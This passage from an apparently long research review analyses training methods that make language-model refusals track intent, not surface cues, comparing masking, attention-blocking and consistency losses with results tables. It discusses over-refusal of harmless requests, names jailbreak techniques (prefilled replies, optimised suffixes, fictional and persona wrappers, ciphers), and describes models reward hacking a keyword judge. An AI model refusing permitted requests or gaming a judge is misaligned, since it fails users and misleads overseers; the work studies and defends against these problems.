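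The score does not separate cues from evidence of intent. "House" scores highly because it helps make the request harmful. *Think Before Refusal* hid sensitive words and found that they had a similar influence on refusal, and Yuan and colleagues found that weakening such words made models comply with more harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by hiding words only to score them. The words stay visible during training, in both harmful and harmless requests, so the model has to use the context.

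Hiding a word is also a cleaner test than deleting or replacing it. *COFT* (2026), a paper on fairness, explains that deleting a word changes the grammar and replacing it adds a new meaning, while a neutral mask of the same length keeps every other token in position.

The score has other limits. Because it takes an absolute value, a word that made refusal less likely can score as highly as one that made it more likely. It also keeps the reasoning fixed. If the reasoning already states that the user wants to destroy a house, hiding "house" in the request may barely affect the refusal, even if that word led the model to refuse.

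Some of the selected tokens are not alarming. For a request about insider trading, they included "knowledge" and "falls", a fragment of "windfalls", and GPT-4o's harmless version mentioned "economic falls". When the team chose tokens at random instead, over-refusal in the fine-tuned 7B model still fell from 48.7% to 35.3%, compared with 28.0% with scored tokens. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding harmless requests of this general kind. Scoring also helped preserve safety, which fell by 4 points with scored tokens and 10 with random ones.

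### Blocking attention to the template

DeShortcut-Align aims to make refusals less dependent on the template by running each harmful training prompt through the model twice, the second time blocking attention to the template tokens. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to the template, 0.2 to "blow up", 0.2 to "house" and 0.1 to the other words. With the template blocked, the other weights double to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the head draws only on the request.

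In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

loss = −log π(y | X) − α · log π(y | X′)

where y is the safe reply, X is the normal prompt and X′ is the same prompt with the template blocked. The second term, with α = 0.5, starts in the third of five epochs and covers only harmful prompts. The model still learns from harmless prompts, but always with the template in view.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the reply itself, so the extra term could train it to repeat a bad reply without the template. To prevent this, a safety gate applies the term only to replies that GPT-4o scores above 0.8. The possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, so only replies that score 1 qualify. Unlike the fine-tuning version, this version includes harmless prompts, for which a reply scores 1 only if it is helpful and acknowledges why the request might look risky.

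The extra term normally has a weight λ of 0.1. To keep it from dominating, the software computes

r = λ · |blocked-template loss| / |policy loss|

and, when r exceeds 10, multiplies λ by 10/r. For example, if the blocked-template loss is 3 and the policy loss is 0.01, r is 30 and the weight drops to 0.033. The limit does not apply once the policy loss is below 0.001. At a policy loss of 0.0005, the extra term would be 600 times as large, so it can take over just when the main signal fades.

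However, the size of the policy loss doesn't reliably indicate the size of its gradient. GRPO uses relative rewards, so good and bad replies nearly cancel in the loss even when they still provide a useful gradient. This also weakens the evidence that the signal faded in the traced run, where the saturated rewards are better evidence than the small policy loss.

### Results for the 7B and 14B models

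The next table gives the percentage of safe replies to harmful prompts, first with the template and then without it. WildJailbreak contains adversarial prompts written by language models. StrongReject contains harmful requests, to which the team applied rewording and persuasion attacks. WildChat contains real user messages.

| Training | WildJailbreak | StrongReject | WildChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
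| 7B, fine-tuning | 84.8 → 77.6 | 99.0 → 77.7 | 86.8 → 76.8 | 90.2 → 77.4 |
| 7B, fine-tuning + DeShortcut-Align | 76.0 → 76.8 | 99.4 → 96.5 | 83.0 → 74.3 | 86.1 → 82.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 100 → 97.2 | 100 → 93.2 | 99.7 → 89.7 | 99.9 → 93.4 |
| 7B, GRPO + DeShortcut-Align | 97.2 → 95.2 | 98.6 → 94.0 | 95.4 → 91.1 | 97.1 → 93.4 |
| 14B, fine-tuning | 92.0 → 85.2 | 99.8 → 96.9 | 94.3 → 81.4 | 95.4 → 87.8 |
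| 14B, fine-tuning + DeShortcut-Align | 80.0 → 77.2 | 99.7 → 97.9 | 86.2 → 78.9 | 88.6 → 84.7 |
| 14B, GRPO | 100 → 95.2 | 99.7 → 85.2 | 98.9 → 83.2 | 99.5 → 87.9 |
| 14B, GRPO + DeShortcut-Align | 93.6 → 92.4 | 99.0 → 96.7 | 92.4 → 84.9 | 95.0 → 91.3 |

Liu and colleagues report that their method shrinks the gap in safety between prompts with and without the template by up to 72%. That figure is for the fine-tuned 7B model, whose gap fell from 12.8 to 3.6 points. The averages are less impressive than this figure suggests, because a gap can also shrink when a model becomes less safe with the template. This accounts for the entire change in the 7B GRPO model, which was no safer without the template than before. The fine-tuned 14B model became less safe both with and without the template.

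The clearest gain was in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with three random seeds. Its average share of safe replies without the template rose from 61.5% to 73.3%, while the share with the template stayed at about 85%.

The over-refusal results are more consistent. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model did not fully answer, and its average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

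| Training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuning | 56 | 24 | 66 | 48.7 | 62.1 |
| 7B, fine-tuning + DeShortcut-Align | 39 | 15 | 47 | 33.7 | 62.8 |
| 7B, GRPO | 70 | 59 | 94 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| 7B, GRPO + DeShortcut-Align | 29 | 17 | 47 | 31.0 | 65.8 |
| 14B, fine-tuning | 43 | 25 | 67 | 45.0 | 67.5 |
| 14B, fine-tuning + DeShortcut-Align | 21 | 6 | 41 | 22.7 | 70.3 |
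| 14B, GRPO | 34 | 23 | 70 | 42.3 | 73.9 |
| 14B, GRPO + DeShortcut-Align | 11 | 9 | 41 | 20.3 | 76.6 |

The other headline figure, a cut of more than 58% in over-refusal, comes from the 7B GRPO model, so no single model achieved both. That model's template gap fell by 44%, and the fine-tuned 7B model's over-refusal fell by 31%. The standard fine-tuned model is also a weak baseline for over-refusal. STAR-1, built on the same 7B model, refused 35.0% of harmless requests, barely more than DeShortcut-Align's 33.7%.

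Accuracy was higher than with standard safety training in all four comparisons. The 14B GRPO model also scored higher than it had before any safety training (74.8%), but almost all of that gain came from a single general-knowledge test.

### What each part contributes

Ablations on the 7B model separate the matched requests from the blocked template. All figures are averages in percent.

| Training | Safe replies, with template | Safe replies, without template | Over-refusal |
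|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90.2 | 77.4 | 48.7 |
| + matched requests | 85.9 | 71.5 | 28.0 |
| + blocked template | 91.1 | 86.2 | 48.0 |
| + both | 86.1 | 82.5 | 33.7 |
| GRPO | 99.9 | 93.4 | 74.3 |
| + matched requests | 98.4 | 85.5 | 28.7 |
| + blocked template | 99.3 | 96.6 | 70.0 |
| + both | 97.1 | 93.4 | 31.0 |

Under GRPO, matched requests alone cut over-refusal by more than half but doubled the template gap, from 6.5 to 12.9 points. This is some of the most direct evidence that weakening one shortcut can strengthen another. Adding the blocked template then returned safety on prompts without the template to its original level, so the full method's score stayed flat at 93.4% because the two effects cancelled out.

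Blocking the template works well for its narrow purpose. Used alone, it made both 7B models safer without the template and did little or no harm when the template was present. The default weight (α = 0.5) may be too low. In the full fine-tuning method, doubling it to 1 raised safety without the template from 82.5% to 86.3%, and the model solved only three fewer of 500 maths problems.

### Does independence from the template mean reliance on intent?

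The ablations suggest that hiding parts of the prompt during training does not help. The GRPO model trained with only the blocked template had the smallest gap of the four GRPO models, 2.6 points, but it still refused 70% of harmless requests. A model can ignore the template and refuse because of a keyword. A model could also judge intent perfectly whenever the template is present and fail without it, because every prompt it trained on had one.

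In supervised fine-tuning, the blocked-template loss covers only harmful prompts, so a model could minimise it by refusing everything when the template is missing. Liu and colleagues did not check for this by measuring over-refusal without the template. They also did not try replacing the template with an unfamiliar one, so the models may have become independent only of the markers that were hidden during training.

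There is more reason to think the combined method improves judgements of intent, because it includes matched requests. Signal detection sensitivity (d′) rises slightly with fine-tuning, from 1.3 to 1.5 at 7B and from 1.8 to 2.0 at 14B, but falls with GRPO, from 2.5 to 2.4 at 7B and from 2.8 to 2.5 at 14B. These estimates are rough because they use the average share of safe replies in place of the refusal rate on harmful prompts, and they are particularly rough for GRPO, where safety was near its maximum. But much of the drop in over-refusal on these benchmarks seems to come from a higher threshold for refusing.

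Results are much more favourable on the 150 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with shared vocabulary. The GRPO model refused nearly all of these prompts. DeShortcut-Align cut refusals of the harmless ones by 62 percentage points, to 32.67%, and barely changed the rate of safe replies to the harmful ones, which raised d′ from about 0.6 to 2.5. A keyword rule could not produce this result, but a rule based on style might, because GPT-4o wrote the harmless test prompts with the same method as the harmless training prompts, whereas the harmful ones came from WildJailbreak. Testing on pairs by an independent writer would show whether the model had learned more than GPT-4o's style.

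The team also tested attacks that do not involve the template, using 100 AdvBench prompts. In the fine-tuned 7B model, DeShortcut-Align raised the defence rate from 70% to 86% against model-written rewording (PAIR), from 86% to 94% against a version that searches a tree of rewordings (TAP), and from 92% to 95% against optimised suffixes. With GRPO, the rate rose from 96% to 100% against PAIR, stayed at 98% against TAP, and rose from 84% to 95% against optimised suffixes.

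Liu and colleagues' own WildJailbreak results make it hard to accept their conclusion that the model does not rely on secondary shortcuts. With the template in place, the method lowered safe replies by 9 points in the fine-tuned 7B model and 12 points in the 14B one. The 7B ablation indicates that the matched requests caused this drop. AdvBench is also a weak test of whether a model still relies on alarming phrases, because it contains so many of them.

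### Hiding the request itself

*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) hides the user's request instead of the template. Reasoning models usually begin by restating the request. The next sentence, which the paper calls the key sentence, tends to show whether the model will refuse or help. The team collected 148 restatements from successful attacks on a safety-trained 8B model and asked the same model to judge each request from the restatement alone. It labelled 80.4% of the requests unsafe, although it had complied with all of them. The test included no harmless requests, so part of that score could reflect a tendency to label anything unsafe.

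Their objective, query-mask modeling, trains the model to write the key sentence k from its restatement u while a mask M covers the request:

loss = −Σₜ log π(kₜ | M, u, k₁…kₜ₋₁)

For a harmful request, the model has to conclude "this is concerning" from its own restatement of what the user wants. This could help when an attack hides the request in a misleading story that the restatement leaves out. But a restatement of the house question will still contain "blow up", so the objective does not prevent the model from relying on keywords.

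Masking reduced the rate of harmful replies by only 1.7 percentage points on average across six safety benchmarks and three model sizes. Extra training on the key sentence without the mask barely helped, so the mask itself seems to matter. A second objective, which trains the model's activations to predict whether a request is safe, reduced the rate by about 6.5 points, and adding the mask reduced it by only another half a point. When Zhou and colleagues used both objectives, compliance with XSTest's harmless questions fell by 4 to 7 points, so some of the added safety may again come from a lower threshold for refusing.

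Other masking methods have different purposes. *Mask2Shield* (2026) hides internal activations instead of prompt tokens. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds a cue, a quarantine marker that appears throughout part of the training text. It leaves the marker out of the loss, so the model learns to respond to it but not to write it. This made the model much safer than an otherwise identical one that also learned to write the marker, though according to the paper the reasons are poorly understood.

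An alternative to hiding words, which removes no information about what the user wants, is to split the same text into different tokens and train the model to respond as it did before. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 6.5% on XSTest's harmless questions before this training and average rates of 6.8% and 6.4% after two versions of it.

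## Do consistency losses teach models to judge intent?

Training a model to respond the same way however its prompt is split into tokens is one case of consistency training. Consistency training presents the same request in several forms and adds a loss that penalises differences between the model's responses. For example, the house question could appear on its own, inside a short story, or as an instruction to a fictional character. Researchers call the surrounding text a wrapper. If the model makes the same decision in every wrapper, the decision can't depend on the wrapper. DeShortcut-Align's blocked-template loss uses the same principle, with the chat template as the wrapper.

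A model's decisions can be consistent and still wrong. For example, it could refuse every request, or every request that contains "blow up". Whether a consistency loss teaches a model anything about intent therefore depends on which requests are in the training pairs and which responses the loss trains the model to give.

### Why a symmetric penalty can backfire

Invariant risk minimisation (2019) trains a predictor to be optimal in each of several training environments, which discourages it from using correlations that hold in only some of them. V-REx (2021) is a simpler related method that minimises the average risk plus a penalty on the variance of risk across environments.

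In safety training, each wrapper is an environment, and the risk could be the share of wrong decisions. With two wrappers, the V-REx loss is

loss = ½(R₁ + R₂) + λ · ¼(R₁ − R₂)²

where the last factor, ¼(R₁ − R₂)², is the variance. Suppose the risk is 0.1 for plain requests and 0.5 for requests inside a story. The mean is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04. The slope of the variance is −0.2 with respect to the plain risk and +0.2 with respect to the story risk, so the penalty pushes the plain risk up as hard as it pushes the story risk down.

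The mean has a slope of 0.5 with respect to each risk, so minimizing it lowers both. The net slope for the plain risk is 0.5 − 0.2λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 2.5. At λ = 5, raising the plain risk from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.46, even though the model makes more mistakes on plain requests and just as many on stories.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the penalty is strong enough and the gradients of the two risks are not parallel, some change to the weights raises the risk in the context where the model does better, leaves the other risk unchanged and still lowers the loss. It doesn't follow that training will make such a change, but the paper's experiments suggest that something like it happens.

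### Anchor Invariance Regularization

Wrappers also differ in how reliable the reward is. Software can check the answer to a multiple-choice question, but an open-ended reply needs a judge, usually another language model, and training can exploit the judge's errors. Wang and colleagues therefore use the checkable versions of each request as anchors. Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), penalises only the open-ended versions:

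penalty = (R_open − sg[R_anchor])²

The stop-gradient operator sg makes training treat the anchor's risk as a constant. If the anchor's risk is 0.1 and the open-ended risk is 0.5, the penalty's slope is 0.8 for the open-ended risk and zero for the anchor's. The penalty no longer rewards the model for getting worse on the anchor, although the anchor's risk can still change because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt.

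The risk depends on replies that the model samples, so AIR estimates the gradient from rewards. The auxiliary loss for the open-ended prompts is

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ (r̄_anchor − r̄_open) · rᵢ · log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reward for reply yᵢ, and r̄_anchor and r̄_open are average rewards. When the open-ended prompts lag behind, the first factor is positive and training makes well-rewarded replies more likely. Wang and colleagues added this loss to GRPO with a weight of 0.0008.

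When the open-ended prompts do better than the anchors, the factor is negative and the loss makes well-rewarded replies less likely. This is meant to counter reward hacking, where replies score well by exploiting the judge. But the formula contains only rewards, so it treats a real improvement the same way, and AIR therefore removes the symmetric penalty's flaw in only one direction. Suppose a model has learned to refuse well in the story versions, where its average reward is 2, but does worse in the multiple-choice anchors, where it is 1. A good story reply with reward 2.5 then gets a coefficient of −2.5, and a bad one with reward −1 gets +1, so the loss favours the bad reply.

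The damage is probably small in practice, because a weight of 0.0008 shrinks the good reply's coefficient to −0.002, while the relative rewards in GRPO are typically around 1. The auxiliary loss matters most when all three replies sampled for a prompt get the same reward, because GRPO then provides no signal.

Wang and colleagues tested the reward-hacking case by replacing the judge with a keyword search that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". A model trained with ordinary GRPO soon earned nearly the maximum reward but did badly according to a stronger judge. With AIR, the model also maximised the keyword reward, but it learned to respond safely according to the stronger judge. The anchors therefore help when the open-ended reward is bad. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the open-ended reward is accurate and the anchor lags.

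The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-14B on moral dilemmas, school maths and AdvBench requests in common jailbreak templates. "New" prompts came from different generating models and procedures than the familiar ones. Group accuracy is the share of requests for which the model handles every version correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 handled 85% of the new safety prompts correctly, but it handled every version correctly for only 26% of the requests. The table shows group accuracy in percent.

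| Training | Safety, familiar | Safety, new | Three domains, familiar | Three domains, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 | 13.7 | 56.7 | 23.1 |
| GRPO + V-REx | 35.4 | 8.8 | 34.4 | 18.3 |
| GRPO + AIR | 84.6 | 60.8 | 69.4 | 56.5 |

The paper's headline gains of 12.71% and 33.49% are percentage-point differences between GRPO and AIR in the last two columns. All three methods trained on the same groups of prompts, so differences in training data can't explain the gains. V-REx made the model less safe, as the analysis predicts, but only slightly lowered its score on familiar maths problems, from 64.6% to 60.7%, where software can check most of the answers.

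It is less certain that AIR taught the model to judge intent. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused anything resembling a jailbreak template would score well, and the main results include no over-refusal rate. The model still solved 94% of the familiar maths prompts, so it wasn't refusing everything. Wang and colleagues also found that different versions of a request became more alike inside the model, with their average distance from the group's centre falling from 86.5 to 71.5. They interpret this as the model mapping the versions to a shared intent, but the distance would also fall if all prompts, harmful and harmless, had moved closer together.

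### Matching outputs or activations

AIR compares rewards. A more direct approach is to have the model copy its own behaviour on the plain request, as Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did in two ways. For output consistency, the original model writes a reply y to the plain request, and fine-tuning then minimises

loss = −log π(y | wrapped request)

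This method, also known as bias-augmented consistency training, originally served to stop models from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions. Activation consistency, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses no replies. It minimises

loss = average over t and l of ‖hₜₗ(wrapped) − sg[h⁰ₜₗ(plain)]‖²

where hₜₗ is the activation at token t and layer l, and h⁰ comes from the original model. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because matching more positions made training unstable. If a wrapper adds text after the request, the loss covers little more than the closing markers. It still helped against such attacks, perhaps because the refusal signal forms at those markers.

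The training pairs wrapped harmful requests in role-play, adversarial prefixes and suffixes, or long lists of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs where the model refused the plain version and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. Their tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar attacks, so the results don't isolate transfer to unfamiliar ones. The first two number columns below give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of harmless requests answered, all in percent.

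| Model and training | ClearHarm | WildGuardTest | XSTest (harmless) | WildJailbreak (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| + output consistency | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| + activation consistency | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| + output consistency | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| + activation consistency | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

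Output consistency stops far more attacks, but Gemini then refuses about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. These prompts and the WildGuardTest attacks both have an adversarial style, so comparing them gives a reasonable estimate of how well the model tells harmful from harmless prompts when the style is similar (d′). Gemini's d′ was 2.1 originally, 2.0 after output consistency and 2.4 after activation consistency, so nearly all of its gain from output consistency here came from a lower threshold for refusing. Gemma's d′ rose from 1.8 to 2.1 after output consistency. There were only 105 harmless prompts, so these differences are rough.

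The training data probably explains much of Gemini's over-refusal. Every target reply was a refusal, so the wrapper alone was a good cue for refusing. Irpan and colleagues expected that mixing in harmless examples with helpful answers would address this, but they left those examples out to compare the methods in isolation. They also note that some other training settings reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less too.

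A related experiment on user opinions suggests that training a model to give matching outputs doesn't make it process plain and wrapped prompts the same way. During this training, Gemma 3 4B's activations for the two prompts moved further apart. Training on activ、ations instead barely reduced the output loss. Identical refusals are therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised the same intent in both prompts. Applying both losses to Gemini worked no better than using the output loss alone, possibly because the activation loss had so little weight that the output loss dominated.

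Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended the comparison to prefilled replies. After output consistency training on these attacks, prefilling no longer increased compliance with harmful requests. Activation consistency training had almost nothing to train on, presumably because a transformer reads from left to right, so a prefilled reply cannot alter the activations of the request before it. They also found some transfer between problems, as output training on jailbreaks alone made a model less likely to adopt users' mistaken opinions.

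### Training on the model's own replies

Output consistency trains on a fixed reply, so the model never gets feedback on what it would itself have written to the wrapped request. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model answer the wrapped request and use a frozen copy, which reads only the plain request, to score each token of that answer:

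δₜ = log π(yₜ | wrapped, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | plain, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Training reduces the average δ. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 after the story version of the house question and begins its answer with that word. If the frozen copy gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 after the plain question, δ is log(0.6/0.001), or about 6.4, and training pushes the word's probability down strongly.

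The later tokens may provide much less signal. If the frozen copy's alignment is shallow, it may well agree with whatever follows a harmful opening, and δ would then be small. On-policy training could therefore pass the frozen copy's weakness on to the trained model. Prefilled replies would test this, but the jailbreak experiments did not include them.

Those experiments were small, with 100 harmful requests for training and another 100 for testing. All were wrapped in role-play or fictional scenarios, so the results measure transfer to new requests within a type of attack seen in training. Attack success fell from between 32% and 38% in the three original models to at most 1% with on-policy training and 4% with output consistency, a difference too small to show which method works better. The difference was larger against an adaptive attacker, which succeeded on 17% and 12% of held-out requests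 against the two Qwen models with output consistency, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training, according to the paper's appendix.

The differences in side effects are much larger. The table gives scores in percent on science questions (GPQA), mathematics (MATH-500) and following instructions (IFEval).

| Model and training | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
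| + output consistency | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| + on-policy consistency | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| + output consistency | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| + on-policy consistency | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, original | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| + output consistency | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| + on-policy consistency | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

No attack succeeded against gpt-oss-20b trained with output consistency, but we can learn little from this because the model barely works. It solves only 7% of the maths problems, most of which it could solve before. On-policy training preserves capability much better, but it still lowers Qwen3-8B's scores by 22 points in mathematics and 19 in science, so "minimal capability degradation" understates the loss.

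The comparison is also somewhat unfair to output consistency. Its runs used a learning rate ten times higher and went through the 100 examples five to nine times, with a single fixed reply for each. Those settings may have caused some of the damage. In both methods, every pair started from a harmful request, so nothing in the jailbreak data penalized refusing all fictional scenarios.

### The same wrappers on harmless requests

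The natural fix is to wrap harmless requests too. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) put each of 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca into seven kinds of wrapper: academic, fictional, safety consulting, hypothetical, role pressure, persona pressure and restrictions on the format of the reply. Every kind of wrapper therefore has the same mix of harmful and harmless requests, so the wrapper doesn't indicate whether to refuse.

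For every wrapped request, the target restates the request without its wrapper, then gives the original model's reply to the unwrapped request. For the story version of the house question, the model would write out the bare question and then refuse. The wrapped examples for each request form an intent group.

Ordinary fine-tuning on this data made Qwen2.5-7B safer but raised its refusals of harmless OR-Bench-Hard requests from 25.7% to 69.7%. The researchers therefore developed two further methods. WIFA-Boost adds a second stage of fine-tuning on the harmful examples and the unwrapped harmless ones. A-GCRT instead adds a loss on each intent group. It computes a score s at the first word after the restatement, equal to the highest raw score of any refusal opening minus the highest of any answering opening. For three wrapped versions of a request, it then minimises

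loss = fine-tuning loss + 0.3 · (variance of s + directional term)

where the directional term is max(0, 5 − s̄) for a harmful request and max(0, 5 + s̄) for a harmless one, and s̄ is the mean score. Suppose the three versions of the house question score 6, 4 and −1. The mean is 3, the variance is 8.7 and the directional term is 2, so the loss pushes the outlier up and the whole group towards refusal.

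The directional term stops the model from being consistently wrong. A model that gives every prompt a score of 5 has zero variance and no directional loss on the house question, but a directional loss of 10 on the balloon question. This is consistent with the experiments, in which Qwen refused 74.5% of OR-Bench-Hard with the variance term alone, 48.7% with the directional term alone, and 17.4% with both.

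The table compares the two methods on three models. Attack success is averaged over 15 kinds of attack prompt not used in training, and the other columns give refusal rates. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Attack success | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless | OR-Bench-Hard, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 48.3 | 88.5 | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| + WIFA-Boost | 9.5 | 96.5 | 20.9 | 56.0 |
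| + A-GCRT | 16.8 | 93.0 | 16.3 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 31.9 | 95.7 | 14.4 | 30.9 |
| + WIFA-Boost | 2.2 | 98.7 | 16.7 | 64.3 |
| + A-GCRT | 2.9 | 98.7 | 12.9 | 38.9 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 61.5 | 93.4 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
| + WIFA-Boost | 17.4 | 99.0 | 24.1 | 36.9 |
| + A-GCRT | 17.5 | 96.0 | 11.4 | 28.5 |

XSTest is the most useful of these tests for intent because it matches harmful questions with similar harmless ones. After A-GCRT, d′ on XSTest rose from 2.8 to 3.4 for Llama and from 2.6 to 3.0 for Mistral, but stayed at about 2.45 for Qwen. Two of the three models got somewhat better at telling the two kinds of question apart. XSTest has only 200 harmful questions, so a few answers could account for much of the change.

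The drop in attack success is large, but five of the 15 "unseen" attacks are persona prompts, which work much like the role and persona wrappers in the training data. On Qwen, A-GCRT cut the average success of these five from 65% to 15%, and that of the other ten from 40% to 18%. WIFA-Boost did as well on the five and cut the success of the other ten to 7%. Both methods do transfer to new attacks, but unevenly. Automated prompt search (AutoDAN) still succeeded 40.5% of the time against Qwen with A-GCRT, down from 72.5%, and WIFA-Boost made Qwen and Llama slightly more vulnerable to cipher attacks.

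Another headline result is less robust because it depends on which model judges the replies. With a Qwen model as judge, A-GCRT raised Qwen's average refusal rate on altered versions of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench from 22.1% to 46.7%. Most of this increase came from requests in a simple cipher, where refusals rose from 10.2% to 97.3%. With GPT-4o as judge, the original model's refusal rate on the cipher requests was already 97.7%, and the average rose only from 48.2% to 59.4%.

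Wu and colleagues' ablations also complicate the idea behind the method. Among models trained to restate the request, the one trained with wrapped harmless instructions refused 69.7% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, compared with 52.9% for one trained with unwrapped harmless instructions. Using the same wrappers for harmful and harmless requests improved safety but did not reduce over-refusal. One likely reason is that the Alpaca instructions contain few alarming words. Another is that all 500 unwrapped examples in the full data set are harmful requests with refusals, so the absence of a wrapper also becomes a cue to refuse. Adding the unwrapped harmless instructions to this data set reduced over-refusal to 46.8%.

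A-GCRT's low over-refusal on Qwen depends on the target value in the directional term. Wu and colleagues chose a target of 5 before exploring alternatives, and it gave 17.4% over-refusal, compared with 29.3% for a target of 2.5 and 49.4% for 7.5. They also used one random seed, and over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose on the other two models. I expect the 17.4% figure to change in a replication.

### What the training pairs cover

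Consistency training teaches a model to ignore only the differences that its training pairs contain. In Wu and colleagues' data, the wrapper surrounds the request word for word, so the model can restate the request mostly by copying it. A-GCRT also computes its score after training has supplied the correct restatement. The group loss therefore teaches the model to make the same decision once it has the plain request, while the ordinary fine-tuning loss has to teach it to find that request. Finding the request is the difficult part when an attack rewrites it or spreads it over several messages.

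The model's decision on the plain request also has to be right. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data for this reason, and warn that training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is named for this risk. Filtering keeps training from copying wrong decisions but doesn't correct them. If a model already answers a mildly worded harmful request even without a wrapper, as Gemma-4 often did, there is no correct decision to copy.

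Most of these methods also assume that the wrapper never changes the intent. This is usually reasonable when the wrapper is a fictional framing around a request for usable instructions. But a question about blowing up a house means something different in an exam for demolition engineers, and training the model to treat the question the same with and without the exam context would teach it to ignore evidence about intent.

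Splitting the same text into different tokens avoids this problem, so it is a cleaner test of how far consistency spreads. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* found that training OLMo-2-7B on harmless prompts alone reduced the success rate of attacks that use unusual token splits only from 40.0% to 31.5%. Yet the same training moved the model's representations of unusually split harmful prompts most of the way towards those of the same prompts split normally. The training data had to include harmful prompts for refusals to carry over as well.

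With output consistency, robustness fell as the number of distinct prompts shrank, and adding more ways of splitting each prompt into tokens did not restore it. Matching activations seemed to need fewer distinct prompts. Matching them at the last position of the prompt was also the only objective that improved resistance to optimised suffixes on all three models, whereas Irpan and colleagues had found output consistency more effective than activation matching against jailbreaks.

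## What do objectives that act on attention achieve?

Consistency losses let a model use any tokens that produce the right response. Other objectives act on attention, which controls what information reaches the reply. One method adds a token used only for judging safety, which the reply can attend to. Attention-head dropout switches heads off at random during safety training, so that refusal can't depend on just a few of them.

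### A token for the safety decision

Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that a model learns which requests to refuse while also learning tone, style and phrasing, which dilutes the safety signal. They therefore add a classification token at the start of the input, as in BERT, an older model suited to classification. A small output layer converts the activations at this token into p, the probability that the text is harmless.

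Tokens normally attend only backwards, so a token in first place can't attend to the request. Li and Kim let this one token attend to all the others in an extra phase of pretraining. None of the others attend to it, so ordinary text prediction is unaffected. In supervised fine-tuning, the token attends to the request but not to the reply, and the reply can attend to it but the request can't. Every harmful training request comes with a refusal, so if the token could attend to the reply, it could encode harmfulness based on words like "I cannot" instead of the request.

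In both phases the loss is

loss = main loss − λ · [ y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 for harmless text and 0 for harmful text. The weight λ is 0.01 in pretraining and 0.1 or 0.01 in fine-tuning. When the token is undecided (p = 0.5), the classification loss is 0.69, so at λ = 0.01 it adds only 0.007 to the total. Li and Kim keep the weight low to protect the model's ability to write.

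The token gives its first verdict before the reply starts. The software then recomputes the verdict as the reply grows, and earlier verdicts determine what the token can see:

- After a harmful first verdict, it attends to the request and the first 10 tokens of the reply.
- After a harmless first verdict, it attends only to the latest 10 tokens of the reply, without the request.
- If the verdict switches from harmless to harmful partway through, it attends to the text from 10 tokens before the switch to 10 tokens after it.

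If the first verdict is harmful, the software starts the reply with "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model completes the sentence. If the verdict becomes harmful later, the software waits for up to three harmful verdicts in a row and then inserts the same words. So if a story disguised the house question well enough to pass at first, the software could still stop the reply once it began to look dangerous. Checking often at first and then less often worked about as well as checking at every step, and added less than 0.2 tokens per generated token.

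Li and Kim trained base Llama-2-7B on 29,600 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows attack success rates (%) for this model, for one fine-tuned on the same data without the token, and for a version that also used preference optimisation on additional data.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | + preference optimisation | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AdvBench) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
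| None (HEx-PHI) | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Prefilled reply (AdvBench) | 92.7 | 12.1 | 0.4 |
| Prefilled reply (HEx-PHI) | 92.7 | 21.5 | 1.2 |
| Optimised suffix (HarmBench) | 41.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Automated prompt search (AutoDAN) | 13.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 38.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
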